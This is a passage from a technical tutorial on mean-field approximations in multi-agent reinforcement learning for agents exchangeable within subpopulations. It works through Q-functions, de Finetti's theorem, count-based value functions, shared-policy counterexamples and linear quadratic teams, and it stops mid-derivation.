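# Mean-field approximations in multi-agent reinforcement learning when agents are exchangeable only within subpopulations

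## Why joint value functions grow too large, and what exchangeability means

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of how several decision-makers, or agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent's best behaviour depends on what the others do, and the number of possible combinations of actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. A mean-field approximation avoids these combinations by having each agent respond to one summary of the crowd, such as its average state, instead of to every other individual. The idea comes from statistical physics, where the particles of a large system are identical. Populations of machines, vehicles or traders are usually mixed, but many divide into subpopulations whose members are interchangeable, and one summary per subpopulation may be enough.

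### Markov decision processes and Q-functions

The standard model of a single learning agent is the Markov decision process. One example is an air conditioner that cools one room. At every time step, the system is in some state s (the room is warm or comfortable), the agent picks an action a (run or idle) and receives a reward r(s, a), and the system moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of choosing each action in each state. The discount factor γ, usually between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as the same reward now.

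The Q-function of a policy is the expected total discounted reward of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards:

Q^π(s, a) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s and a₀ = a.

Everything after the first term is again a sum of this kind, one step later, so the Q-function satisfies a recursion, the Bellman equation:

Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) π(a′ | s′) Q^π(s′, a′), where the sum runs over all s′ and a′.

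Many learning algorithms estimate these numbers from experience. An agent can then improve its policy by taking the action with the highest value in each state. For one air conditioner with two states and two actions, the function is a table with four entries.

Control theorists usually minimise costs, while computer scientists maximise rewards. Carmona and Laurière (2026) note in *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* that the two conventions are mathematically equivalent, and they use costs. Some authors also omit the discount factor. In *Natural Actor-Critic Converges Globally for Hierarchical Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2019) define the Q-function as the expected sum of future costs, each minus the long-run average cost.

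With N agents, the state and the action become lists, s = (s₁, …, s_N) and a = (a₁, …, a_N), and the Q-function takes both lists as arguments. If the agents form a team, they share one reward and look for the joint policy that maximises it. If each agent i has its own reward rᵢ(s, a), there is one Q-function per agent, and usually no joint policy is best for everybody, since the best policy for one agent depends on the policies of the others. Learning makes this harder because each agent's environment changes while the others revise their policies, and the classical convergence proofs for a single agent require a fixed environment.

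### The curse of dimensionality

One hundred air conditioners of this simple kind have 2¹⁰⁰ joint states and 2¹⁰⁰ joint actions, so a table of joint values needs 4¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, entries. Each additional machine quadruples the table. Ten machines need about a million entries, which fit easily on a laptop, but twenty need about 1.1 trillion. This exponential growth is called the curse of dimensionality, and it occurs even when the environment has a small, fixed number |S| of states. With N agents and k actions per agent, the table still has |S|kᴺ entries. Carmona and Laurière add that neural networks can reduce the storage, but exploring the joint actions may still take a lot of data and computation.

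There is one case in which the large table is unnecessary. Suppose that each room's temperature depends on its own machine alone, that the team's reward is a sum of separate rewards, one per room, and that each machine's policy depends only on its own room. Then the joint Q-function is a sum of N small ones,

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s₁, a₁) + … + Q_N(s_N, a_N),

and 400 numbers describe all hundred machines. Coupling in the rewards destroys this. If the grid operator charges a penalty whenever more than 60 machines run at once, nobody can work out what machine 17 contributes without knowing what the other 99 are doing. Coupling in the transitions destroys it too, even when the rewards stay separate. If each machine blows its waste heat into a courtyard and warms the neighbouring rooms, the future comfort of room 17 depends on the neighbours' actions. One step later it depends on the neighbours' neighbours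 as well, so that the influence spreads to agents that never meet directly. In the general problem both couplings are present, and Luo and colleagues name them together as the reason why the joint Q-function becomes infeasible to learn as the number of agents rises.

But if the machines and rooms are all alike, most of the 10⁶⁰ entries are redundant. It makes no difference to the team whether room 17 is warm and room 42 comfortable, or the other way round. If only the number of machines in each of the four state-action pairs matters, the hundred machines have 176,851 distinct configurations. "Alike" needs a definition that makes this reduction correct.

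### Exchangeable agents and subpopulations

Arabneydi and Mahajan (2016), in *Linear Quadratic Mean Field Teams*, gave the definition that much of the later work on subpopulations builds on. Write the dynamics as a function of the joint state, the joint action and a list of random disturbances w = (w₁, …, w_N), one per agent:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t), w(t)),

and let c(s, a) be the cost of one time step. Let σ be the operation that swaps entries i and j of a list and leaves the rest alone, so that swapping 2 and 4 turns (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄, s₅) into (s₁, s₄, s₃, s₂, s₅). Agents i and j are exchangeable if their states, actions and disturbances come from the same spaces and if, for all s, a and w,

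f(σs, σa, σw) = σ f(s, a, w) and c(σs, σa) = c(s, a).

The condition on f means that swapping the two agents and then running the system for one step gives the same result as running it for one step and then swapping them. The condition on c means that the swap does not change the cost. When each agent has its own reward, the natural counterpart is that the swap exchanges the two agents' rewards as well as their states, so agent i receives what agent j would have received before the swap, and the other agents' rewards are unchanged.

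A system is partially exchangeable if its agents divide into K subpopulations such that any two agents in the same subpopulation are exchangeable. Arabneydi and Mahajan illustrate this with a company that helps to balance an electricity grid by controlling the air conditioners of several neighbourhoods. Machines of the same cooling capacity and type (window, split or packaged) have, to a first approximation, the same dynamics and cost. Three types in four capacities would make twelve subpopulations, whether the company controls a thousand machines or a million. This is only an approximation because two identical machines in differently insulated houses are not exactly exchangeable. Luo and colleagues mention strategy games with several kinds of units and cities with several kinds of road junctions as other cases where full exchangeability is not credible.

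Exchangeability is transitive, since if i is exchangeable with j, and j with k, then three successive swaps exchange i with k. Every system therefore has a coarsest division into subpopulations, and permuting agents within them leaves the system unchanged. Every system is also partially exchangeable with K = N, where each agent forms its own subpopulation, so the definition is useful only when K is much smaller than N. Carmona and Laurière describe models that relax the assumption of a homogeneous population as rare, and say that those with several subpopulations typically have two.

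*On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang and Lawry, 2026) shows that a shared reward does not make team members exchangeable. If two agents share the reward r(a₁, a₂) = a₁, only agent 1 has any influence on it. Identical hardware is not enough either. Suppose four identical agents form a ring, and each catches an infection from its left-hand neighbour. If agents 1 and 2 are infected, three are infected a step later; if agents 1 and 3 are infected, all four are. Both starting points have two infected agents, so the count does not determine what happens next, and swapping agents 2 and 3 changes the outcome.

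The ring does have a symmetry, since rotating it by one place changes nothing. Wang and Lawry assign two agents to the same type if some admissible relabelling of the whole system carries one to the other and, for every policy, evaluating the relabelled policy gives the correspondingly relabelled values. If rotations are admissible, the four agents in the ring are of one type, although no two of them are exchangeable in the sense of Arabneydi and Mahajan. Exchangeability, the stricter notion, is the relevant one for mean-field methods because a count or an average discards all information about which agent is where. Wang and Lawry also note that some agents of the same type fail every test that compares dynamics and rewards piece by piece. Their differences cancel in the values, so failing the swap conditions does not prove that two agents differ in a way that matters.

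The Q-function has the symmetry of the system only if the policy has it too. Under a policy that runs the odd-numbered machines and idles the even-numbered ones, swapping machines 17 and 42 can change the value, even if the machines are identical. When all members of a team see the full joint state, the team's optimal Q-function does have this symmetry. Swapping two exchangeable agents everywhere in the Bellman equation for the optimal values leaves the equation unchanged. With γ below 1 and bounded rewards, that equation has exactly one solution, so the swapped function equals the original: Q*(σs, σa) = Q*(s, a).

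### Exchangeable random variables: de Finetti's theorem

Statisticians use "exchangeable" differently, to describe random variables. A sequence X₁, X₂, … is exchangeable if its joint distribution stays the same under every reordering of finitely many terms. If each variable is 0 or 1, the probability of a particular sequence then depends only on how many zeros and ones it contains. *De Finetti reductions for partially exchangeable probability distributions* (2018) starts from this fact.

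De Finetti's theorem describes what such a sequence looks like when it is infinite. In the form that Fortini and Petrone (2024) give in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, it has two parts. With probability one, the empirical distribution of the first n terms converges, as n grows, to a limit F that is itself random. And once F is fixed, the terms behave as independent draws from it:

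P(X₁ ∈ A₁, …, Xₙ ∈ Aₙ) = ∫ F(A₁) ⋯ F(Aₙ) dπ(F),

where π is the probability distribution of F. Suppose that somebody secretly picks one of two coins, which land heads 30% and 80% of the time, and tosses it for ever. The tosses are exchangeable but not independent, because every head makes the 80% coin more likely. The long-run share of heads is either 0.3 or 0.8, and before the tossing starts nobody can tell which.

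De Finetti's theorem can fail for finite sequences. If both balls are drawn from an urn that holds one white and one black ball, the two draws are exchangeable, but no mixture of independent draws from a single distribution reproduces them, since every such mixture gives some probability to two balls of the same colour. A finite version of the theorem exists, but some of its mixture weights may be negative. *Finite Partially Exchangeable Laws are Signed Mixtures of Product Laws* (2016) extends this finite version to partial exchangeability, in which the variables fall into K classes and reordering them within each class leaves the joint distribution unchanged. When all K classes are infinite, the partially exchangeable form of de Finetti's theorem gives K random distributions F₁, …, F_K, which may depend on one another. Given all of them, the variables are independent, and those in class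 k follow F_k.

The resemblance to subpopulations of agents is close, but exchangeability of agents depends only on the functions f and c. It places no condition on how the starting states or disturbances are distributed, and Arabneydi and Mahajan's results hold even when those random variables are not exchangeable. Two identical air conditioners in identical rooms are exchangeable agents even if one room always starts the day hotter. Fortini and Petrone also stress that de Finetti meant exchangeability as an observer's judgement that the order of the observations carries no information, not as a physical property.

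If the agents are exchangeable and all follow the same policy, and their starting states and disturbances are exchangeable as random variables, then their states remain exchangeable random variables at every later time. De Finetti's theorem can then be used. Carmona and Laurière use it to argue that the empirical distribution converges to a limit as the population grows.

A third usage is easy to confuse with both. Nguyen, Kumar and Lau plan for large populations by computing policies from the number of agents in each state. They take the notion of "finite partial exchangeability" from lifted inference, a branch of probabilistic modelling that exploits symmetry. There the term is defined relative to a statistic T, a function of all the variables. *Exchangeable Variable Models* (2014), following Diaconis and Freedman, calls variables partially exchangeable with respect to T if any two assignments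 with the same value of T are equally probable. The number of ones in a binary sequence is such a statistic. Nguyen, Kumar and Lau continued with models in which agents affect each other through their collective influence, not their identities, in *Credit Assignment For Collective Multiagent RL With Global Rewards* (2018). Luo and colleagues point out the clash of names. They regard finite partial exchangeability as a generalisation of homogeneity across all agents, whereas their own notion requires homogeneity only within each subpopulation. From here on, "partially exchangeable" always refers to a system that satisfies the swap conditions within subpopulations.

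### Means and distributions

"Mean field" can refer to either of two summaries of a subpopulation. The empirical mean, which Arabneydi and Mahajan use, is the average of the agents' state or action vectors. The empirical distribution, which contains more information, is the fraction of agents in each state or taking each action. For example, four rooms at 22 °C have the same mean as two rooms at 18 °C and two at 26 °C, but a different empirical distribution. If the cost is the number of rooms above 25 °C, it is zero for the first group and two for the second, so no function of the mean can represent it.

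Whether the mean suffices depends on how the agents interact. In a system with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, for example, the agents affect one another only through means. The mean is also equivalent to the distribution when each agent's state is one of d categories, encoded as a vector with a 1 in that category's position and zeros elsewhere, because averaging these vectors gives the fraction of agents in each category.

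Separate empirical distributions of states and actions can lose information about which actions are taken in which states. Suppose two rooms are warm, two are comfortable, and two machines are running. The machines may be cooling the warm rooms or the comfortable ones. Both distributions are the same in either case, but the consequences are opposite. An exact summary therefore has to record states and actions jointly, as the 176,851 configurations above do. For this reason, Carmona and Laurière use a mean field that is a distribution over state-action pairs.

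### Why averages fluctuate by about 1/√n

Let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent random variables, each with variance v. Their sum has variance nv, because independence makes the expected product of any two different variables' deviations from their means zero, leaving only the n individual variances. Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², so the average has variance v/n and standard deviation √(v/n), which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

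If each of n machines runs with probability one half, independently of the others, the share that is running has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. That is 5 percentage points for 100 machines and half a percentage point for 10,000. When a population is divided into subpopulations, the standard deviation of each subpopulation's running share depends on its own size n_k rather than the total population size N. For a subpopulation of 25 machines, it is 10 percentage points, even if the whole city has 10,000 machines.

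The 1/√n rule depends on independence. If every pair of terms has correlation ρ > 0, the variance of the average is v(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n), which never falls below ρv however large n is. A heatwave that strikes every room creates this kind of correlation. Such a shock is called common noise, and it keeps the mean field random even in an infinite population, just as the share of heads stays random when nobody knows which coin is in use. The 1/√n rule then applies to the fluctuations that remain after conditioning on the common noise.

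The 1/√n rate holds for the average of a fixed bounded function of the state, such as the share of warm rooms. If the error is measured over the whole distribution, for instance by the Wasserstein distance (how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other), the rate depends on the dimension of the state. Carmona and Laurière cite a theorem for agents with finitely many states and actions and no common noise. Under its regularity conditions, the expected discounted value of a policy in the N-agent system differs from its value in the limit by an amount of order 1/√N.

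### Symmetry and large numbers are separate steps

Mean-field arguments often combine two replacements. The first uses symmetry to replace the agents' identities with a summary. If the summary is rich enough, such as the joint count of states and actions in each subpopulation, this replacement is exact for any number of agents, even two. But the count is still random, since nobody can predict exactly how many rooms will be warm an hour from now. The second replacement, which relies on there being many agents, swaps the random summary for a deterministic value. This is an approximation, and its error depends on the sizes of the subpopulations. A method that needs only the symmetry has no approximation error to control. Taking the mean-field limit as well gives a simpler, often deterministic, model, but requires showing that the error is small.

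A mean-field approximation needs more than a large number of agents. Carmona and Laurière also list weak coupling as an assumption, meaning that no single agent may have much influence on the others. Suppose that N radios share a channel and the team earns a reward of 1 when exactly one of them transmits, and 0 otherwise. The radios are exchangeable, and the number of transmitters fully determines the reward. If each radio transmits independently with probability 1/N, the expected number of transmitters is 1, so a model that replaces the random number by its expectation predicts a reward of 1. The true expected reward is (1 − 1/N)^(N−1), which is about 0.37 for a hundred radios and does not increase as N grows.

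The failure comes from the reward's sensitivity to the summary. A Lipschitz constant bounds how much a function's output can change per unit change in its input. If the reward is a function of the share of agents that transmit, with Lipschitz constant L, then replacing the random share with its expectation introduces an error of at most L times the share's typical fluctuation. For a fixed L, this error vanishes as the population grows. With the radios, however, one agent's decision changes the share by 1/N and can change the reward by 1, so L is N. The share fluctuates by about 1/N, so the error bound stays near 1 however large the population is.

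## Agents with finitely many states: counting replaces identities exactly

When every agent has finitely many states and actions, counts can replace the agents' identities exactly because the optimal Q-function, Q*, has the same symmetry as the dynamics and rewards. For discounted problems, this symmetry follows from the earlier uniqueness argument. A second proof uses value iteration, the standard algorithm for computing Q*, and also covers problems that end after a fixed number of steps.

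### A proof by value iteration

Let σ swap two agents of the same subpopulation, and suppose that every such swap satisfies

r(σs, σa) = r(s, a) and P(σs′ | σs, σa) = P(s′ | s, a).

Value iteration starts from Q₀ = 0 and repeats the update

Qₘ₊₁(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Qₘ(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over all joint states s′ and the maximum over all joint actions a′. Qₘ(s, a) is the most that the team can expect to earn in m steps if it begins with action a in state s.

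Q₀ is constant, so swaps do not change it. Now assume that Qₘ(σs, σa) = Qₘ(s, a) for all s and a. A swap merely rearranges the list of joint states, so the sum may run over σs′ instead of s′, and likewise the maximum over σa′ instead of a′. The update at the swapped point is then

Qₘ₊₁(σs, σa) = r(σs, σa) + γ Σ P(σs′ | σs, σa) max Qₘ(σs′, σa′).

The two symmetry conditions remove σ from the reward and the transition probability, and the induction hypothesis removes it from Qₘ. This leaves Qₘ₊₁(s, a), so by induction every Qₘ has the symmetry. When γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, Qₘ converges to Q*, so Q* has the symmetry too. *ESP* (2023), which builds symmetry into multi-agent learning, uses the same induction for symmetries in general. *Breaking the Curse of Many Agents* (2020) uses the uniqueness argument instead, for a population controlled through a single central action.

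Let M_k(x, u) be the number of agents in subpopulation k that are in state x and take action u. If two joint state-action lists have the same counts, some reordering within subpopulations turns one into the other, and every reordering is a series of swaps. Q* therefore takes the same value on both lists, so it depends only on the counts.

### The noise needs the same symmetry

The proof assumes symmetric transition probabilities, but exchangeability of agents is a condition on f and leaves the distribution of the disturbances w open. Since f(σs, σa, σw) = σf(s, a, w), and swapping twice changes nothing,

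P(σs′ | σs, σa) = Pr[f(σs, σa, w) = σs′] = Pr[f(s, a, σw) = s′].

This equals P(s′ | s, a) if σw has the same distribution as w, but may not otherwise. Suppose each of two air conditioners cools its room when running unless it jams. One jams half the time and the other a tenth of the time. If the jam is the disturbance, f has the same form for both machines, and they satisfy the swap conditions. But running only the reliable machine cools a room with probability 0.9, while running only the other does so with probability 0.5. The counts are the same in both cases, so they cannot determine the value.

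In *Deep Teams*, Arabneydi and Aghdam (2019) therefore also assume that the disturbances within each subpopulation are exchangeable random variables. These disturbances may be correlated between agents, as when a heatwave affects every room. The initial states may have any distribution because the Q-function is conditioned on the current state.

### The size of the table

With |S| states and |A| actions there are |S||A| state-action pairs. To count the ways of distributing n_k agents over them, draw the agents as a row of n_k dots and insert |S||A| − 1 dividers. Each arrangement of dots and dividers is one possible set of counts, and choosing the dividers' positions fixes it. Since the counts of different subpopulations can occur in any combination, the full table has

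∏ C(n_k + |S||A| − 1, |S||A| − 1)

entries, where the product runs over the K subpopulations and C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things out of n. For the hundred air conditioners, with two states and two actions, there are four pairs and three dividers:

| Division of 100 agents | Counts per subpopulation | Entries in the table |
|---|---|---|
| one subpopulation of 100 | C(103, 3) = 176,851 | 176,851 |
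| two of 50 | C(53, 3) = 23,426 | about 5.5 × 10⁸ |
| four of 25 | C(28, 3) = 3,276 | about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| ten of 10 | C(13, 3) = 286 | about 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| a hundred of 1 | C(4, 3) = 4 | 4¹⁰⁰, about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ |

The table for a single subpopulation grows with the number of agents like a polynomial of degree |S||A| − 1. The degree is 3 here, so doubling the team to 200 machines multiplies the table by about eight, to 1,373,701 entries. The table sizes of separate subpopulations multiply, so a finer division needs a larger table even when the division is correct. Splitting the hundred machines into two halves makes the table about 3,100 times larger, and putting each machine in its own subpopulation brings back the full joint table.

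The number of local states matters just as much. A single subpopulation of a hundred agents, each with ten states and three actions, has about 6 × 10²⁸ possible counts. Arabneydi and Aghdam's method is polynomial in the size of each subpopulation but exponential in the number of local states, and they call it tractable only for small state spaces.

### From counts to individual actions

A planner who knows Q* as a function of the counts can choose how many agents in each state should take each action. Sanjari, Saldi and Yüksel (2024), in *Optimality of Symmetric Independent Policies under Decentralized Mean-Field Information Sharing*, follow earlier work by Bäuerle and write this as a Markov decision process. Its state is the empirical distribution of the agents' states. Its action is an empirical distribution of state-action pairs that agrees with that state, such as "of the 60 warm rooms,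 cool 45". The action doesn't specify which 45 rooms to cool, so that still has to be decided.

*Permutation Invariant Policy Optimization for Mean-Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) infers from the symmetry of Q* that the policy of picking the best joint action is also symmetric, but this inference requires the best joint action to be unique. If two rooms are warm and the grid can supply only one machine, running machine 1 and running machine 2 are equally good. Swapping the machines leaves the joint state unchanged but turns one of these actions into the other, so no rule that picks just one of them can be symmetric.

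A planner who addresses the agents by name can break the tie arbitrarily. Breaking it is harder when the agents decide for themselves, each applying the same rule to what it observes and randomising independently. Sharing one policy in this way is attractive because there is only one policy to learn, and many learning systems do it, but it can reduce performance.

### Two exchangeable agents that should not share a policy

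Arabneydi and Mahajan give a small counterexample in a footnote. Two agents each start in state 1 or 2, with all four combinations equally likely. Each chooses action 1 or 2, and its choice becomes its next state. The team then incurs a cost C > 0 if both agents are in the same state, and no cost otherwise. The agents are exchangeable. If agent 1 always chooses 1 and agent 2 always chooses 2, the cost is always zero. Under any shared policy, the agents sometimes choose the same action, so the expected cost is positive.

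Its size depends on what the agents observe. If each sees only its own state, let p be the overall probability that the shared rule picks action 1. The starting states are independent, so the agents choose the same action with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is at least one half. The best shared policy therefore has expected cost C/2. If the agents also see the counts, the lowest expected cost falls to C/4. When their states differ, the rule "keep your own state" separates them. When their states are the same, nothing distinguishes them, so the best they can do is each toss a coin, which fails half the time.

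*Communication-Efficient Actor-Critic Methods for Homogeneous Markov Games* (2022) has a theorem that seems to contradict this: in a game with symmetric transitions and rewards, all agents can share one policy without loss. Its proof assumes an optimal joint policy under which agent i acts in state s as agent j would if the two were swapped. When both agents are in the same individual state, swapping them changes nothing, so they must choose from the same distribution. In the two-agent example, no optimal pair of independent choices uses the same distribution for both agents. The step is sound if no two agents are ever in the same state, as with robots that cannot occupy the same spot.

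Symmetry guarantees something weaker. Relabelling the agents in a policy only relabels the resulting values, as *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves for a model with many identical minor components and one major one. So if a policy is optimal for a team with a common cost, all its relabelled versions are optimal too, and so is picking one of them at random. In the example, a single coin toss could decide which agent takes action 1. This policy treats the agents alike and incurs no cost, but it correlates their choices, and each agent has to learn the outcome of the toss and its assigned role. Sanjari and colleagues use this averaging to prove that a team of any finite size has an optimal policy whose joint distribution is the same under every relabelling. They call such a policy exchangeable, and stress that it need not consist of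 identical, independent rules.

Convexity removes the difficulty. If the average of two admissible policies is admissible, and its cost is no higher than the average of their costs, then the agents can average over all relabelled versions of an optimal policy to get one common rule. Sanjari and Yüksel (2018), in *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams*, prove that identical policies are optimal for a class of teams where each agent acts once. *Decentralized Exchangeable Stochastic Dynamic Teams in Continuous-time, their Mean-Field Limits* (2024) proves that convex teams of finite size have a symmetric optimal policy in continuous time, but for other teams it proves only that an exchangeable optimal policy exists. A finite action set is never convex, since it has no action halfway between, for example, running a machine and leaving it idle.

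### Sharing a policy in large teams

The loss can vanish as the team grows. *Optimality of Independently Randomized Symmetric Policies for Exchangeable Stochastic Teams* (Sanjari, Saldi and Yüksel, 2020) gives an example in which each of N agents picks 0 or 1 without observing anything, and the cost is the squared difference between the share of ones and one half. If N is even, assigning 0 to the odd-numbered agents and 1 to the even-numbered ones gives zero cost. A shared deterministic rule makes all agents choose the same action, so the cost is 1/4. If each agent tosses its own fair coin, the expected cost is the variance of the share, 1/(4N), which is 0.125 for two agents and 0.0025 for a hundred. With infinitely many agents it is zero. Randomisation is essential here because it spreads agents over both actions without distinguishing between them.

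Their general results start from an optimal exchangeable policy for N agents. Drawing 50 names out of 100 without replacement makes the agents' actions slightly dependent, but the actions of any few agents are close to independent coin tosses, and get closer as the team grows. Diaconis and Freedman's finite version of de Finetti's theorem makes this precise. In the limit, the policy becomes a mixture of policies under which all agents follow the same rule independently. A mixture's performance is the average of its components' performance, so some component does at least as well as the mixture, and the agents can use it without shared randomness.

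The 2020 theorem concerns agents that see only their own observations, and compares shared policies with other policies under the same restriction. The 2024 result makes a stronger comparison, with a planner who sees every agent individually. Sanjari and colleagues prove that in an infinite team, where each agent sees its own state and the empirical distribution of states, a shared, independently randomised policy based on this information is as good as any policy of the planner. In a finite team, the same policy comes within some ε_N of the optimum, and ε_N tends to zero as N grows, though they do not prove how fast. One part of the error would typically be of order 1/√N if the dynamics and the cost are Lipschitz, but they leave the other part to future work.

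These theorems require the cost to be a fixed, continuous function of the empirical distribution. The example of radios sharing a channel violates this condition. If one designated radio always transmits and the others stay silent, the team earns a reward of 1 in every step. If all radios must share a policy, the best one is to transmit with probability 1/N, and its expected reward stays well below 1 however large N is.

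A large N does not help either if the subpopulations are small. Suppose a team consists of 5,000 copies of the two-agent example, where each pair is its own subpopulation and the team's cost is the average over the pairs. The team has 10,000 agents, but if each sees only its own state and the members of every pair share a policy, the average cost is still at least C/2. The theorems of Sanjari and colleagues are for one exchangeable team. Treating each agent's subpopulation as a part of its state that never changes would not extend them to subpopulations of fixed size, because the starting states in the 2024 paper are independent draws from one distribution, which would make the sizes random.

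### Planning with a shared policy

Arabneydi and Aghdam require all agents in a subpopulation to follow the same rule. They defend this on grounds of fairness. Users of a power grid may revolt against an allocation that favours some of them, even if it minimises the total cost, and spreading a load evenly over servers makes a network more robust. Every agent observes its own state and the empirical distribution of states in each subpopulation, and the team plans by working backwards from the last time step. For each possible set of state counts, it picks a rule for each subpopulation that maps states to actions, choosing the rules together to minimise the current cost plus the expected future cost. At run time, each agent looks up its subpopulation's rule for the current counts and applies it to its own state.

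This makes the table much smaller. A hundred machines in one subpopulation have 101 possible state counts, and there are only four functions from two states to two actions, so the planner compares 404 combinations at each step, against 176,851 entries for the unrestricted Q-function. For two subpopulations of 50, it compares 41,616. The restriction that allows this saving can reduce performance, and the loss can be larger with deterministic rules than it was in the two-agent example, where such rules would make two agents in the same state always collide. Arabneydi and Aghdam acknowledge that randomising can improve a fair strategy, and suggest treating the parameters of a randomised rule as actions, so that "toss a fair coin" becomes a third action.

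To carry out the plan, the team needs the probabilities of the next counts. If the disturbances are independent, the number of agents that move from state x to state y is binomial, and the number in y afterwards is the sum of these independent numbers over all x. Arabneydi and Aghdam also state a more general formula for computing the next distribution of states directly from the current one, the local rules and the empirical distribution of the disturbances. That formula fails for finite teams. Suppose one room is warm and the other comfortable, and a disturbance flips the state of exactly one of them, each with probability one half. Afterwards both rooms are warm or both are comfortable, but the formula gives one of each. The proof wrongly treats the two outcomes as equal, when exchangeability of the disturbances only makes them equally likely. The backward recursion remains valid if the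 planner uses the correct transition probabilities.

### Learning from counts: a fleet of 8,000 taxis

In larger problems, there are too many possible sets of counts to list. *Policy Gradient With Value Function Approximation For Collective Multiagent Planning* (Nguyen, Kumar and Lau, 2018) studies a taxi fleet in a large Asian city, using a year of GPS records to estimate demand. It divides the city into 81 zones and the day into 48 half-hour steps. In each step, every taxi decides whether to look for passengers in its current zone or move to another, and the aim is to maximise the fleet's total revenue. With 8,000 taxis, there are about 10¹⁵²⁶⁸ ways to assign a zone to each. Counting the taxis per zone reduces this to about 4 × 10¹⁹³, which is still far too many for a table.

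All taxis share one randomised policy, which takes a taxi's zone and some of the counts as its input. Under such a policy, the expected revenue depends only on the distribution of the counts, so a simulator can draw the numbers of taxis moving between zones without following any individual taxi. This step is exact for a fleet of any size. The approximation lies in the neural networks. The method is an actor-critic algorithm, in which one network (the actor) represents the policy and another (the critic) estimates the Q-function and guides the policy's updates. The critic has the form

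Q(s, a) ≈ Σ n(i, j) f(i, j, o),

where n(i, j) is the number of taxis in zone i that take action j, o is what a taxi in that zone observes, and f is the learned contribution of one such taxi.

Fitting this sum directly to the fleet's total revenue worked badly. Nguyen and colleagues instead fitted each f(i, j, o) to the future revenue of a single taxi that takes action j in zone i, which they could compute backwards in time from the sampled counts. The old training error is at most the new one multiplied by the fleet size, so reducing the new error also limits the error in the total. On the 8,000-taxi problem, the two variants that trained the critic on total revenue did not converge. The most reliable variant trained the critic on individual revenues and also updated the policy with each taxi's own contribution.

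The experiments varied how many of the counts a taxi sees. With 8,000 taxis, a policy that used demand and taxi counts in a taxi's own zone and its roughly eight neighbours earned 64% more than one that used only the taxi's location. It earned 20% more than a policy that used only the taxi's location and the number of taxis in its own zone, which implies that adding this one count to location raised earnings by about 37%. Some of the gain from the neighbouring zones may come from a larger network, because that policy had two hidden layers of 18 units and the simpler ones had none. An earlier method by the same group, which stored the policy as a table over ranges of counts, could not exploit the extra information. Even with two ranges for each of the nine counts, it needed 512 pieces per time step and had not converged after 30,000 iterations.

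Nguyen and colleagues also compared their method with an older one that plans with the single most likely counts instead of random ones. With 8,000 taxis that saw only their location, the older method did just slightly worse. It did worst of all the methods in a second test, where 20 robots crossed a congested five-by-five grid. Larger fluctuations in the counts of a small population could explain this, but so could the older method's inability to produce policies that respond to counts. Each test had a single subpopulation, so although Nguyen and colleagues say that the model can handle several types of agent, they did not test this.

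## Linear dynamics and quadratic costs: subpopulation means are enough

Counting the agents in each state is useful only when there are few possible states. Room temperatures vary continuously, so two rooms almost never have exactly the same temperature, and counting saves almost nothing. But if the next state is a linear function of the current states and actions, and the cost is quadratic in them, exchangeable agents affect one another only through the means of their subpopulations. These means summarize the agents' influence exactly, even when states are continuous, and are a shorter summary than the counts. The single-agent version of this problem is the linear quadratic regulator, a standard model in control theory and a common approximation to more complicated systems.

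### Why symmetry leaves only the means

Let x_i be the state of agent i and u_i its action. The joint dynamics are

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t),

where w is a random disturbance. Suppose for now that all N agents belong to one subpopulation and that each state is a single number. The entry of A in row i and column j is then the effect of agent j's current state on agent i's next state. Exchangeability requires that swapping rows i and j, and then columns i and j, leaves A unchanged. Such swaps can carry any diagonal entry to any other position on the diagonal, so all diagonal entries are equal. They can also carry any off-diagonal entry to any other off-diagonal position, so those are equal too. The matrix therefore has the form

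A = αI + β11ᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and 11ᵀ is the matrix filled with ones. Multiplying it by the joint state gives

(Ax)_i = αx_i + βN x̄,

where x̄ is the mean state. The other agents enter only through x̄. The matrix B has the same form, and so does the matrix of a quadratic cost, for which xᵀ(αI + β11ᵀ)x = αΣx_i² + βN²x̄².

With K subpopulations, symmetry also makes every agent in subpopulation l affect every agent in subpopulation k equally, so the total effect is a constant times n_l x̄_l. Arabneydi and Mahajan prove that any partially exchangeable linear quadratic system can be written as follows. For agent i in subpopulation k,

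x_i(t+1) = A_k x_i + B_k u_i + D_k x̄ + E_k ū + w_i,

and the cost of one step is

x̄ᵀH̄x̄ + ūᵀR̄ū + Σ_k (1/n_k) Σ_i (x_iᵀH_k x_i + u_iᵀR_k u_i).

Without a subscript, x̄ and ū are the lists of all K mean states and mean actions, and the inner sum runs over the agents of subpopulation k. States and actions may now be vectors. The weights are called H because Q is reserved for Q-functions. The sizes of these matrices do not depend on the number of agents, although their entries may, since D_k contains factors such as n_l. The result does not require large subpopulations, and it holds regardless of what the agents can observe.

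### Separating deviations from means

For agent i in subpopulation k, define the deviations

x̃_i = x_i − x̄_k and ũ_i = u_i − ū_k.

Every member of the subpopulation receives the same terms D_k x̄ and E_k ū, so these cancel when the subpopulation's average is subtracted:

x̃_i(t+1) = A_k x̃_i + B_k ũ_i + w̃_i.

Averaging the dynamics gives an equation for the means alone,

x̄(t+1) = Āx̄ + B̄ū + w̄,

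where Ā has the blocks A_1, …, A_K on its diagonal, plus the rows D_1, …, D_K, and B̄ combines the B_k and E_k in the same way.

The cost separates too. Substituting x_i = x̄_k + x̃_i into the average of x_iᵀH_k x_i produces a cross term proportional to the sum of the deviations, which is zero. What remains is

(1/n_k) Σ_i x_iᵀH_k x_i = x̄_kᵀH_k x̄_k + (1/n_k) Σ_i x̃_iᵀH_k x̃_i.

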